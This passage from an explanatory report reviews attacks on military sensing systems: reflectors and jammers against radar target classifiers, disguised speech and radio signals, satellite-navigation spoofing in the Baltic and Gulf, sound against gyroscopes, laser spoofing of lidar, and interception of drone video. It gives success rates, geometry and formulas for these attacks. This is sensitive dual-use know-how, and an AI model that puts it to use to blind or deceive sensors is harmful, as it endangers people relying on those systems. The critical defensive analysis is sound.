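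*SAR-PATT* (2024), a study of attacks on SAR classifiers, notes that changing the pattern on a vehicle's surface doesn't change the pixels of a SAR image. The attacker has to alter properties such as the surface's roughness or how much energy it scatters. The cheapest tool is a corner reflector, three metal plates at right angles that send a radar wave back the way it came. According to Zhang and colleagues, a reflector one foot (30 centimetres) wide can have a radar cross-section of 500 square metres, so it returns as much energy as a metal sphere about 25 metres across. Radar-absorbing paint reduces the energy returned, but they consider it too expensive for objects on the ground.

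### RAND's reflector simulation

Zhang and colleagues tested reflectors in software on MSTAR, a 1990s US military collection of radar images showing ten types of vehicle. Each original image shows one centred vehicle, and published models classify more than 99% of these images correctly. The team used a harder version, in which the detector has to find vehicles in larger scenes and identify their types.

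They scored the detector by mean average precision (mAP). To calculate it for one type of vehicle, the tester ranks the detector's boxes from most to least confident and works down the list. Precision, *P*, is the share of boxes so far that are correct. Recall, *R*, is the share of real vehicles found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots one against the other,

AP = ∫₀¹ P(R) dR

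and mAP is the mean of these areas over all the types. Suppose a scene holds two tanks and the detector's three boxes are, in order, right, wrong and right. It finds the first tank at a precision of 1 and the second at a precision of 2/3, so its average precision is about 83%.

The detector's mean average precision (mAP) was 57% on clean scenes. It fell to 32% when the team digitally added the echo of a one-foot reflector to the centre of each vehicle. Reflectors scattered at random around the scene left it at 57%. After the team retrained the detector on vehicles with centred reflectors, its mAP recovered to 56%.

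A detector loses points for calling a tank a bulldozer as well as for missing it, so the drop from 57% to 32% doesn't mean that another quarter of the vehicles went undetected. A force looking for any vehicle might still investigate a misidentified one.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reflectors are a poor tactical choice because the defender can retrain the detector, and because simple software without any AI can pick out bright spots, which may prompt someone to send a camera. The argument about bright spots is strong, at least where a force has cameras to spare. The retraining result only partly supports their conclusion, because the detector was retrained to handle one reflector in one position. To find more damaging positions, they tried every location on a few images, and found that three reflectors did the most harm when grouped near a single vehicle. But they did not report how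 well the retrained detector worked against reflectors that an adversary had moved.

### Does it help to compute where the reflectors go?

Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated an adversary who calculates the positions. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker knows the direction from which the radar will look. This team dropped that assumption and searched for one arrangement that would work from all sides. The computer solves

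max_Θ (1/N) Σ L(f(I_n + R_n(Θ)), y)

Here *I_n* is one of *N* real MSTAR images of a vehicle, each taken from a different angle, and *R_n*(Θ) is the simulated radar image of the reflectors from the same angle. The model *f* classifies the sum of the two, *y* is the vehicle's true type, and *L* is again the loss. A corner reflector returns a strong echo over about 90 degrees, so four of them cover the full circle. Θ consists of 13 numbers: two coordinates and a tilt for each reflector, plus one reflector's compass direction, which determines the other three because the reflectors are set at right angles.

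The computed arrangement fooled the model on 69.1% of the images it had classified correctly. The rate was 82.2% with eight reflectors and 40.7% with three. When the attacker knew the viewing angle exactly, a single reflector reached 99.2%, although the team measured this on the same images it had used to place the reflector. The gap between 69.1% and 99.2% suggests that assuming a known angle accounts for some of the high success rates in earlier studies. That assumption is more reasonable for a satellite, whose passes a crew can predict, than for an aircraft.

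When Lemeire and colleagues tested four reflectors in random positions, still facing in four directions, the reflectors fooled the model only 7.4% of the time. The team concludes that the computed positions exploit weaknesses in the model rather than just adding bright spots. But a random position can be anywhere in the scene, and RAND had already found that reflectors scattered around a scene have no effect. In the one arrangement that the team publishes in full, for a self-propelled howitzer, all four reflectors are within about 3.6 metres of the centre, on the vehicle or right beside it. A fairer test would compare the computed positions with those a soldier would choose when simply bolting four reflectors to the hull. Until someone runs that test, it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from computing the positions and how much from putting the reflectors close to the vehicle.

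The formula simplifies reality by adding the reflectors' echo to the vehicle's echo, as if the two did not affect each other. A wave may bounce from the hull to a reflector and back, and the vehicle may block the radar's view of a reflector on its far side. Lemeire and colleagues acknowledge both omissions. They also assume that the attacker knows the radar's specifications and can mount every reflector precisely, even where one might block a hatch or a sight.

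### False echoes from a transmitter

An adversary can also transmit false echoes to the radar. A device called a digital radio frequency memory records an incoming pulse and sends back an altered copy. As noted earlier, RAND argues that such a device also fools people, so its owner has no reason to target only the algorithm. Zhang and colleagues say that the emitter must track the radar very accurately, and they leave its effectiveness to a specialised study.

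The argument depends on whether a person also looks at the image. In RAND's scenario, people review only what the software reports, so an adversary who makes the software miss a target doesn't have to fool a person too. A disturbance that has to fool only the model might also be weaker than one that hides a ship from a person, and so harder to notice. Two recent papers try to create roughly this kind of disturbance.

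*An Active Jammer-Based Adversarial Attack Method Against SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, submitted in 2025) describes a simulated jammer whose signal combines with a vehicle's echo before the radar forms its image. A search procedure adjusted the jammer's energy, coverage and phase to fool the model with a fairly weak signal. The attack succeeded 90.88% of the time on average across six models, and 71.31% of the time against the most resistant, the Swin Transformer. An attack designed against one model succeeded against another at most 75.57% of the time.

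Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, used software to dim ships in radar images by subtracting a computed pattern from each ship's pixels. The detector's mAP50 (the mAP when a box has to overlap the true one by at least half) fell from 97.9% to 37.2%, and the share of ships missed rose from 4% to 41%. The change was hard to see in the image, but false alarms rose from about 4 per 100 images to about 102. In a force that reviews every reported target, the extra false alarms would probably alert the reviewers to the attack.

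Zhang, Qin and Wang envisage producing the pattern with a jammer, which would be much harder than subtracting pixels. Two waves darken the image only if they arrive out of step. If the jammer matches the echo's strength exactly but misses perfect opposition by an angle ε, the remaining amplitude, as a fraction of the original, is

|1 − e^{iε}| = 2 sin(ε/2)

A phase error of 20 degrees leaves 35% of the echo's amplitude. An error of 60 degrees leaves all of it, and a larger error makes the ship brighter on radar. At a wavelength of 3.1 centimetres, 60 degrees corresponds to a path difference of about 5 millimetres.

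None of these attacks has left the computer, as the table shows.

| Work | What the attack changes | Reported result | Built and measured outdoors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (RAND) | One reflector at the centre of each vehicle | mAP falls from 57% to 32% | No; echo added to images |
| *SAR-PATT* | Surface properties of a 3D model of a vehicle | Up to 97.87% of images misclassified | No; ray-tracing simulator |
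| Zhou and colleagues | Echo, combined with a jammer's signal | 90.88% success on average | No; simulated echoes |
| Lemeire and colleagues | Four reflectors on and near a vehicle | 69.1% success from unknown angles | No; echo simulated and added to images |
| Zhang, Qin and Wang | Brightness of a ship | mAP50 falls from 97.9% to 37.2% | No; pixels subtracted |

The terminology in this field can mislead. *SAR-PATT* describes its 97.87% as a result "in the physical world", but the result comes from a simulator. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) is explicitly digital and warps the finished image. Lemeire and colleagues state that the literature contains no validated flight test of a physical attack on SAR recognition. Unpublished military trials may exist. The published percentages measure how models respond to simulated echoes, and each team simulated them differently, so the percentages are a poor basis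 even for ranking the attacks.

### When static beats a computed attack

Signals intelligence includes intercepted speech, and software can identify the speaker. Unlike the truck's crew, the adversary produces this signal himself and can alter it before sending it, as long as his own side can still understand the message.

Zhang and colleagues tested four ways of disguising a voice, using recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers and a public speaker-identification model. Three were crude, and the fourth was a computed attack that adds static too faint for listeners to notice. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had designed it to make transcription software write down a phrase of the attacker's choice. In the RAND team's own trial, the software transcribed a recording of "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward".

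| Treatment of the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed disturbance | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Reduced sampling rate | 32% |

The sampling rate is the number of measurements per second in a recording. Zhang and colleagues report that cutting it by 10% significantly reduced accuracy, although the human ear would not notice the change in sound.

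They take the results to mean that computed attacks on speech models are less effective than traditional manipulation, even when the attacker is omniscient. The experiment doesn't support a claim that broad. The attacker had full knowledge of a transcription model, but the team measured the damage to a speaker-identification model, so the attack had to transfer to a different model and task. An attack computed against the speaker-identification model itself would very likely have done better, though the table can't show whether it would have done more damage than lowering the sampling rate.

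The model was fragile even against the crude methods, losing 50 percentage points to a change that requires no knowledge of its weights, training data or even existence. Poor radios and bad reception cause similar changes every day, so a force could lose much of its ability to identify speakers without any enemy action. It should test the model on the recordings it collects before paying for protection against computed attacks.

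The methods also differ in how easily a defender can respond. To counter the reduced sampling rate, Zhang and colleagues suggest training a model on many rates, or converting every recording to the lowest one. In their plots of the clips' statistical properties, the three crude treatments formed clearly separate groups, while the computed disturbance was much harder to tell apart from ordinary speech. An adversary who needs to confuse a model only once might therefore choose static, while one who wants to stay hidden for a year would have more reason to put effort into the computed attack, if it survived transmission.

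Zhang and colleagues tried transmitting altered audio clips with a small software-controlled radio and found that noise made the attack useless. But the unaltered clips also arrived too noisy for the software to transcribe, so the trial mainly showed that the radio link was bad. They also describe FAKEBOB, a later attack that only requires querying a speaker-recognition model. Its developers reported success rates of 70% to 100% over the air, but such tests usually put a loudspeaker next to a microphone in a quiet room.

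*Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) measured how far the success rate of attacks on speaker-recognition models fell when the attacks were played through nine combinations of devices. The average drop was 66.5% for attacks designed on and aimed at RawNet, which learns directly from the raw waveform, but zero for those designed on and aimed at a ResNet model, which works from a fixed summary of the sound's frequencies. Most attacks designed on one model and used against another showed drops of between 2% and 12%, but a small drop is hard to interpret because the success rate of an attack that rarely worked before playback could not fall much.

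### Classifiers that recognise a type of radio signal

A radio transmitter carries data by varying the strength, phase or frequency of a wave, and the scheme it uses is called its modulation. A listener who identifies the modulation learns something about the equipment that sent the signal, even if encryption hides the message. Automatic modulation classifiers use machine learning to identify it from a series of paired numbers that record the wave's strength and phase at each instant. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) uses signals of 1,024 pairs and a classifier that chooses among 24 types of modulation.

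The evasion attacks that *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) describes add a small disturbance δ to the signal *x*, as others do to an image. The simplest is the method RAND used on its image classifier,

δ = ε · sign(∇_x L(f_θ(x), y))

where the gradient ∇_x L shows how the error responds to each number in the signal, and ε limits the size of the change. Stronger methods repeat the step many times or search for the smallest disturbance that works.

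On a computer, δ reaches the model exactly as calculated. Over the air, a hostile transmitter and the original sender usually stand in different places, and the receiver picks up

r = hx + gδ + n

Here *n* is noise, and *h* and *g* describe how each path weakens its signal and shifts its phase. If the disturbance arrives with a phase error φ, the increase in the model's error is roughly proportional to

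|g| cos φ

A phase error of 60 degrees halves the effect, 90 degrees removes it, and at 180 degrees the disturbance helps the classifier. An attacker who doesn't know the path can't control the phase error, and the effect averages to zero over all possible phases. On real paths, reflections from buildings and hills make the attack harder by adding delayed copies of the signal. The attacker can design a disturbance that works tolerably over many paths, much as patch designers average over many viewing angles, but this usually makes it weaker on any one path.

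A sender who disguises his own signal avoids much of the problem, because he adds the disturbance δ before transmission. The receiver picks up h(x + δ) + n, and the disturbance stays in step with the signal. *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) studies this case with an eavesdropper who uses a classifier and may filter what he intercepts. The disguise must still fool the classifier after any filtering and leave the message readable to the intended recipient. The study tests it on stored signals covering 26 modulation types at 20 noise levels.

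Noise also weakens an attack planted during training. *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats* (2026) reports that its backdoor worked more often as the signal became clearer. Against one type of network, its success rate reached about 80% when the signal was 16 decibels, or roughly 40 times, stronger than the noise. An interceptor listening from far away seldom receives a signal that clear, so distance alone may make the backdoor less effective.

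Recent research on these classifiers relies heavily on signals made or stored in a computer. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026), which proposes a defence, generates its signals from random bits. Such tests are useful for comparing attacks and defences under identical conditions, but they can't show how often a disturbance would work between two real antennas. The nearest recent measurements are the playback experiments with speech, which involve sound over short distances. A radio trial should also include plain noise of the same power as the computed disturbance, because RAND's voice test showed how much damage static can do.

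### Thermal cameras and sonar

A thermal camera records the heat that objects give off. A coloured print at the same temperature as the vehicle roof beneath it would be faint or invisible in the image, so an attacker would have to heat, cool or insulate parts of the vehicle, or cover them with material that radiates differently. Results for printed patches therefore can't be assumed to apply to thermal detectors.

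The claims about sonar are stronger than the evidence offered for them. The poisoned sonar model that Shaza Arif imagines in The Forge is possible in principle, but she cites no experiment on an underwater classifier. RAND's study tested cameras, radar and speech, but not sonar.

A disturbance computed to deceive a sonar classifier at one distance could easily reach it in a different form at another. A hostile radio transmitter faces the same difficulty, but it is harder to overcome underwater. Suppose a ship tows a loudspeaker at a depth of 50 metres and a hydrophone listens at the same depth, one kilometre away. Some of the sound travels straight to the hydrophone, and some reflects off the surface, travelling about 5 metres further. At 1,500 metres per second, the reflected sound arrives 3.3 milliseconds late, which is one full cycle of a 300-hertz tone. The surface also inverts the wave,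 so the two copies largely cancel. At two kilometres, the extra path is only half as long, and the two copies of the same tone reinforce each other. This example leaves out the seabed and the bending of sound by layers of warm and cold water.

A crew can change the noise its ship makes by running different machinery or altering speed. This may fool a trained sonar operator as well as a model, in which case the deception is an old one. To find out whether the model is easier to fool, a navy would have to test both on the same recordings.

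## How can false signals make a sensor report the wrong position or measurement?

A drone's model can draw a correct box around a truck while the system reports the truck in the wrong place, because the coordinates come from a satellite-navigation receiver rather than the camera. An adversary can cause this error by transmitting false signals to the receiver, without altering the truck, the image or the model. Sound and laser light can similarly corrupt other sensors' measurements.

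### Why false timing gives a false position

GPS is the best known of the global navigation satellite systems (GNSS). Each satellite broadcasts its own position and the time of transmission. The receiver notes when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. Its own clock is slightly wrong, which adds the same error to every distance:

ρ_i = ‖r − s_i‖ + c·b

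Here ρ_i is the measured distance to satellite *i*, *r* is the receiver's position, *s_i* is the satellite's position, *c* is the speed of light and *b* is the clock error. The three coordinates of *r* and the clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs four satellites.

A version with one dimension shows what false timing does. Suppose transmitters stand at both ends of a road of length *D*, and the receiver is at distance *x* from the first. The measured distances are ρ₁ = x + cb and ρ₂ = D − x + cb. Subtracting one from the other removes the clock error and gives

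x = (D + ρ₁ − ρ₂)/2

If a false signal from the first transmitter arrives one microsecond late, ρ₁ grows by 300 metres and the computed position moves 150 metres along the road. If both signals arrive one microsecond late, the clock error changes but the position does not. For the same reason, a spoofer that sends a full set of false signals from one antenna gives every receiver that locks on to them the same false position, wherever the receivers are.

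The satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, so their signals are weak at the ground, as *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) explains. Jamming drowns out these signals so that the receiver stops giving a position, while spoofing makes it report a wrong one. According to *Self-Supervised Federated GNSS Spoofing Detection with Opportunistic Data* (2025), attackers often jam first to break the receiver's lock on the real satellites. The simplest form of spoofing, called meaconing, rebroadcasts genuine signals after a delay, so the receiver computes the position of the antenna that recorded them. Attackers can also forge new signals because the civilian format is public. Armed forces encrypt their own GPS signals, but cheap drones and merchant ships generally carry civilian receivers.

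### From a false position to a false label

To locate a truck on flat ground, the drone's software calculates

T = P + h·tan θ·u

where *P* is the drone's position on the map, *h* its height, θ the angle between the lens and the vertical, and *u* the direction in which the camera points. If the receiver reports P + e, the software places the truck at T + e. An error of 150 metres moves every detection in the frame by 150 metres in the same direction. A false height matters too, since an error of 50 metres with the lens 60 degrees from vertical shifts the truck by about 87 metres. The model's box, class and confidence stay the same, so the operator sees nothing odd in the video. If a second sensor reports the truck at its true coordinates, data-fusion software, which combines the outputs of several sensors, may count two trucks.

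Sending a sensor false signals is the older kind of deception, because it would also mislead software without any machine learning. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates sensor spoofing from attacks on a model's predictions. But it treats spoofing as physical and attacks on predictions as digital, so a printed patch, which is a physical object used to attack a model's predictions, fits neither category.

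The false position can still damage the learning later. Developers can label aerial images automatically by laying a map over them, so that software marks a building wherever the map has one. If the drone recorded a false position, the map and the image don't line up. For a square building of width *w* and a shift *d* along one side, the overlap between the label and the real building, as a share of the area they cover together, is

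(w − d)/(w + d)

If the label for a building 20 metres wide shifts 5 metres to one side, its overlap with the building (shared area divided by combined area) falls to 60%, and a 10-metre shift reduces it to 33%. At 20 metres the label covers only the ground beside the building, and the example trains the model to treat the building as background. A constant shift across many images would probably train the model to draw its boxes to one side, while a few scattered errors might do little harm. Aligning each image with a trusted reference picture before labelling would catch most of these shifts. Governments and ship trackers have documented interference that produces false positions, but the resulting false labels are inferred from the geometry.

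### Interference in the Baltic, Ukraine and the Gulf

Public counts often mix jamming with spoofing. Incidents in Swedish airspace rose twentyfold between 2023 and 2025 and peaked at 248 in June 2025, according to Swedish Transport Agency data obtained by The Times and cited in Dnes.bg's *Как руската електронна война принуждава корабите да се откажат от GPS?* Ships in Estonian waters have reported at least 60 incidents since the start of 2024, mostly jamming with some spoofing. A station on the Danish island of Bornholm registered 30 cases of both kinds in part of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025 and 11 in 2024, according to Dagens PS's *Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön* (2026). Several German warships briefly lost GPS during an exercise in the Gulf of Gdańsk in April 2025, which suggests jamming, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Królewiec zgłusza sygnał GPS na wschodnim Bałtyku*.

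On 21 and 22 November 2026, aircraft reported heavy interference around Stockholm. *Baltijos regione užfiksuoti neįprasti GPS trikdžiai* (tv3.lt) reports that an official of the Swedish Transport Agency said this was probably the first time there had been so much disruption over several days. The agency did not say who was responsible. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) reports that a Danish naval officer pointed to Russia and that an analyst suspected a ship with its tracker off. The press called the episode jamming, but the public map behind the stories only marks areas where more than 10% of aircraft had trouble, which isn't enough to tell jamming from spoofing.

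*Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* describes massive jamming and spoofing in Ukraine but gives no counts. BlackSeaNews' *Від Балтійського до Чорного моря* (2026) describes an open-source map for 3 November 2026 that shows interference along almost all of NATO's eastern flank. Such maps rely on reports from aircraft, and airliners have avoided Ukraine since 2022, so the maps have the least data where the interference is probably worst. Much of the interference is defensive. The Estonian researcher Ivo Müürsepp says in ERR News' *GPS interference across the Baltic region is eroding satellite navigation reliability* that Russia's devices mainly protect strategic sites from drones.

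The signs of spoofing are clearer in the Persian Gulf. At least 1,000 civilian ships had navigation trouble after 28 February 2026, and some of them received false signals in place of genuine ones, according to the tracking firm Starboard in The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf*. Starboard named Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar as possible sources. On 10 March, ships off the Emirates falsely appeared to sail in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz, as Schuler (2026) reports in *Electronic Fog of War*. The tracking platform MarineTraffic contrasted these lines with clusters of ships at a single point, which it associates with jamming. Clusters are arguably a sign of spoofing too, because receivers locked on to one spoofer all compute the same position, whereas a jammed receiver gives no new position. The trouble continued into the autumn, affecting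 up to 1,000 ships a day in November, according to Harding (2026) in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*.

### Ships that were somewhere else, or nowhere

Large ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), mainly to avoid collisions. The position normally comes from the ship's satellite receiver, so spoofing the receiver also falsifies the broadcast. Crews can also falsify the broadcast themselves. Global Fishing Watch, a group that monitors shipping, found that in February 2023 four tankers broadcast false tracks in the Black Sea while they were hundreds of miles away. In November 2026, an Iranian tanker with no track record signalled that it had passed a US blockade. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) treats this as a probable deception.

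The fabricated warship tracks of 2020 and 2021 were different because the ships apparently weren't broadcasting. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* begins with nine Swedish naval vessels that appeared to be on manoeuvres on 4 and 5 February 2021. The Swedish Navy confirmed that the positions were false. The analysts identified a distinctive pattern in the AIS messages behind these tracks, searched a global database for it, and found it in the tracks of nearly 100 naval vessels, most of them American or European. They compared the tracks of 15 with satellite images taken at the same time. The images showed no ship at the positions given in messages with the pattern, but they did show a ship in the right place when the same vessels sent normal messages.

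One false track showed the British destroyer HMS Defender sailing to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol on 18 and 19 June 2021, while a webcam showed her in port at Odessa. Four days later she actually sailed through disputed waters off Crimea, and Russian forces claimed to have fired warning shots. The analysts don't know who made the false tracks or how the tracks got into the data. The tracks came only from shore stations, never from satellites, and one station supposedly picked up a ship more than 300 miles away, far beyond normal range.

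Armed forces and commercial firms use models to flag unusual ship behaviour in such data. One common design predicts a ship's next position from its recent track and raises an alarm when

‖p_t − p̂_t‖ > k

where *p_t* is the reported position, *p̂_t* the predicted one and *k* a threshold. Crude spoofing sets off alarms everywhere. Pole Star Global's *The Strait of Hormuz Has Become a Digital Minefield*, a press release from a company that sells tracking data, counts 231 ships with suspicious positions among 3,396, including a tanker apparently travelling at 102 knots. If ten smugglers were also raising alarms, reviewers would find one for every 24 ships they checked. Raising *k* would cut the false alarms but let some smugglers through, and retraining on the spoofed months could teach the model that sudden jumps near Hormuz are normal. A smuggler could then falsify his own track and pass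 for another victim.

A fabricated track has the opposite effect. The warship tracks followed plausible routes at plausible speeds, so a model that checks only movement would not flag them. A model that also flags entry into territorial waters would raise a false alarm about an incursion. Global Fishing Watch identified the false tracks from details of the message format, which a more careful forger could copy. Comparison with satellite images is much harder to fool, but for many tracks no image covered the ship's supposed location at the right time.

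The same comparison can generate training labels. A developer who wants a ship detector for radar images can use AIS positions to mark the ships. A fabricated track then puts the label "ship" on open water, and a real ship with a spoofed position goes unlabelled. Requiring a bright spot under each label would remove the first error but not the second.

### Sound against gyroscopes and cameras

A drone stays level with the help of a gyroscope, a chip in which a tiny vibrating structure responds to rotation. Sound at the structure's natural frequency can shake it and make the chip report rotation that isn't happening. In a 2015 experiment, Yunmok Son and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, found that seven of 15 types of gyroscope resonated. They then played sound at close range to two drones with vulnerable chips, and one of the two crashed in all 20 trials. The other eight types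 of gyroscope didn't resonate, which suggests that the choice of chip can be a defence.

Cameras use similar sensors to steady the picture. If the gyroscope reports a false rotation, the stabiliser moves the lens or the image sensor to cancel it and creates the blur it should prevent. The length of the blur in pixels is roughly

f·ω·t

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, ω the false rotation rate and *t* the exposure time. With a focal length of 1,500 pixels, a false rotation of 10 degrees a second and an exposure of a fiftieth of a second, the blur is about 5 pixels long, a sixth of the length of a truck that spans 30. At a thousandth of a second it is a quarter of a pixel, so bright daylight, which allows short exposures, protects the camera.

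*Giving AI a Headache* (2026) reports that sound still disturbs video enough to mislead a detector. In its examples, the detector missed a cup and several bowls, and labelled a traffic light as a person. The earlier *TPatch* (2024) combined sound with a printed patch that fools a detector only when the image blurs in a particular way. Although it has a trigger, this is an evasion attack rather than a backdoor. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) extends the idea to software that tracks objects from frame to frame, using simulated blur.

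Distance is the main obstacle for the attacker. In open air, sound pressure is inversely proportional to distance, so a loudspeaker that works at one metre would have to produce 50 times the pressure to work at 50 metres. Sound is therefore a more plausible threat to a parked vehicle or a fixed camera than to a drone in flight.

### Laser pulses against lidar

Like radar, lidar measures distance from the delay of an echo, but it uses laser pulses. A false pulse that arrives 67 nanoseconds after the sensor fires makes the sensor record a point 10 metres away. Creating a false object requires many such pulses, timed to match the sensor's scan. An attacker can hide a real object without this timing by flooding the sensor with rapid pulses, which scatter the measured points at random.

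Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested lidar spoofing outside the laboratory in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in February 2025. Their roadside device found a moving car's lidar with an infrared camera, used a motor to track it and fired a laser at it from 110 metres. The table compares their results with earlier ones.

| Attack | Target | Attacker's distance | Result |
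|---|---|---|---|
| Laser, adding points (2020, history) | Older lidar | 5 m | At most 200 false points |
| Radio interference (2024, history) | Lidar feeding object detectors | 5 m | Hid an object; over 16,000 false points on one model of lidar |
| Laser, removing points (2025) | Car at 60 km/h | From 110 m to 20 m | At least 96% success |
| Laser, removing points, adapted to newer lidars (2025) | Car at 60 km/h | Success held until 40 m | 100% success |

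The first row comes from *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) and the second from *PhantomLiDAR* (2024). At 60 kilometres an hour, a car takes 5.4 seconds to cover the 90 metres between the start of the attack and the point where it can no longer brake in time. In a full test, a car driven by the Autoware software crashed into a mock vehicle.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on autonomous vehicles, describes how missing lidar points can lead to a missed object, a planning error and then a collision, provided that lidar dominates the data fusion. A vehicle that brakes for anything its camera detects would still brake for an object the lidar missed, if the camera detected it. Sato and colleagues also assumed a straight, flat road and a known lidar height, so an army vehicle bouncing across a field would be harder to attack this way.

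Some newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses at random, which defeats attacks that have to follow the scan. Others add a fingerprint, which is a pattern of spacing between pulses that lets the sensor recognise its own light. Sato and colleagues overcame the fingerprint by using knowledge of the scan's timing to fire their laser faster without overheating it, and removed at least 96% of the points within the angle they attacked. A more complex fingerprint needs more laser energy, which could harm people's eyes. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a prototype chip whose fingerprint uses the strength of the pulses as well as their timing. The chip preserved 73% of the points under attack. Newer devices therefore resist false objects fairly well, but none of these results shows a lidar that keeps all its points under attack.

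Some vehicles also use lidar to find their own position, by matching its points to a stored map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used laser spoofing on real vehicles to shift the position estimates of three such systems by more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a traffic lane.

### Which checks catch a false position?

Cryptographic authentication lets a receiver verify that a navigation message came from a real satellite. It stops forged messages but not replays of genuine signals, and most receivers don't support it, as *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) points out. A replayed signal arrives late, by 10 microseconds if the detour adds 3 kilometres, and a good clock can reveal the delay. But a clock that drifts by one part in ten million could be wrong by that much after 100 seconds without a signal, which gives the attacker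 another reason to jam the receiver first.

A receiver with several antennas can also check for spoofing by measuring the direction of the signals, because real satellites are spread across the sky, while a single spoofer's signals all come from one place. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) warns that several coordinated spoofers can defeat this check, though that takes far more equipment and planning.

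Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation without any outside signal, and the drone can compare its satellite position with the one they imply. A sudden jump of 150 metres would stand out at once. But a constant error *a* in measured acceleration grows into a position error of

½·a·t²

An acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts an inertial position estimate off by 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 after ten, so a comparison with the satellite position has to allow for that margin. A false satellite position that drifts by 20 centimetres a second stays within it, at 12 metres after one minute and 120 after ten. Many systems also use the satellite position to correct the inertial sensors continuously, so a slow drift corrupts the measurement that should expose it. Better sensors narrow the margin but cost more, and an adversary close enough to disturb the gyroscope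 with sound could attack both the satellite and inertial measurements.

In visual navigation, the drone compares its camera view with stored pictures of the ground and computes its position from the match, without using radio. One transmitter can't mislead it across a whole region, and an adversary would have to change many landmarks to shift the match, so it is probably the strongest check on a slow drift. But it relies on a camera model, which has the weaknesses to altered scenes described earlier, and snow, darkness or shelling can ruin the match even if no enemy intends it. The stored pictures also need reliable coordinates. If a force built its map from drone footage and some of those flights were spoofed, even a perfect match to that footage would give the wrong position.

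## What can an adversary do on the communication link?

The radio link between a drone and its ground station carries video frames, detections and the aircraft's position. An adversary who can reach it might read the traffic, block or degrade it, alter messages or insert new ones, or replay old ones. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the secret key can read it. Authentication adds a tag, a short number that the sender computes from the message and a key:

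t = MAC_k(m, n)

Here MAC stands for message authentication code, *m* is the message, *k* is the key, and *n* is a counter or time-stamp that shows when the sender produced the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. With a 128-bit tag, a forger without the key would guess the right tag about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts.

| Adversary's action | Encryption | Authentication | Counter or time-stamp |
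|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Hides content, but not the size and timing of packets | No effect | No effect |
| Blocking or degrading | No effect | Rejects damaged packets but cannot restore them | Reveals gaps and delays |
| Altering or inserting | Unreliable alone | Stops anyone without the key | No effect alone |
| Replaying | No effect alone | Old messages still pass | Rejects old messages if the clock or counter is right |

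### Reading: the Predator video

In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal's *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (Gorman, Dreazen and Cole, 2009) reported that Iranian-backed Shiite fighters in Iraq had intercepted live video from American Predator drones, using programs such as SkyGrabber, which cost $25.95 online. US forces found the footage on captured laptops. In *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'*, the Christian Science Monitor objected to the headline because the drones sent their video unencrypted, and anyone with a satellite dish, a computer and the software could receive it.

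The US government had known about the gap since the Bosnian campaign in the 1990s, but the Pentagon assumed that local adversaries wouldn't know how to exploit it. AFP's *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009) reported no evidence that the militants could control the aircraft or interfere with their flights. It also said that adding encryption to a decade-old system meant upgrading several components of the link, which may help explain why the gap stayed open so long.

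The militants could use the footage to see what the drones were watching. A modern adversary could also use it to build a substitute model, by labelling the vehicles in the footage and training a detector on them. The frames show the camera's resolution, colours and compression, and the heights and angles from which it films. Zhang and colleagues found only a small benefit from matching the defender's images more closely, but footage of the right place may help more when making a physical patch. The patches that worked in Adelaide were made using several hundred photographs of the test sites, and one minute of video at 30 frames a second contains 1,800 frames, though many are nearly identical.

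Intercepted video is more useful to an adversary if it has the detector's boxes drawn on it. Each frame then shows the target model's output, so the adversary can train a substitute model to copy that output without querying the target. He can also look for his own trucks in the footage and see which ones the detector missed.

Encryption prevents all of this as long as the key stays secret, but it doesn't hide the pattern of traffic. *Video QoE Metrics from Encrypted Traffic* (2025) estimated the picture quality of encrypted video and reports that its ratings were right 90.2% of the time. An eavesdropper might similarly infer when a drone's camera starts to move, because a changing scene usually takes more data to describe. Sending packets at a constant size and rate would hide this but use extra capacity, which a weak link may not have.

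### How a worse picture changes the answer

If a jammer blocks the link completely, the operator at least knows that the video has stopped. But a partly jammed link still delivers a picture, and the model keeps producing answers from it.

Drones compress video before sending it. A common standard, H.264, stores a few complete images, called keyframes, and describes the frames between them as differences from earlier ones. It also discards fine detail, and discards more when the link has less capacity. Even an adversary who can only reduce the link's capacity may therefore cause the drone's own software to remove detail that the detector needs.

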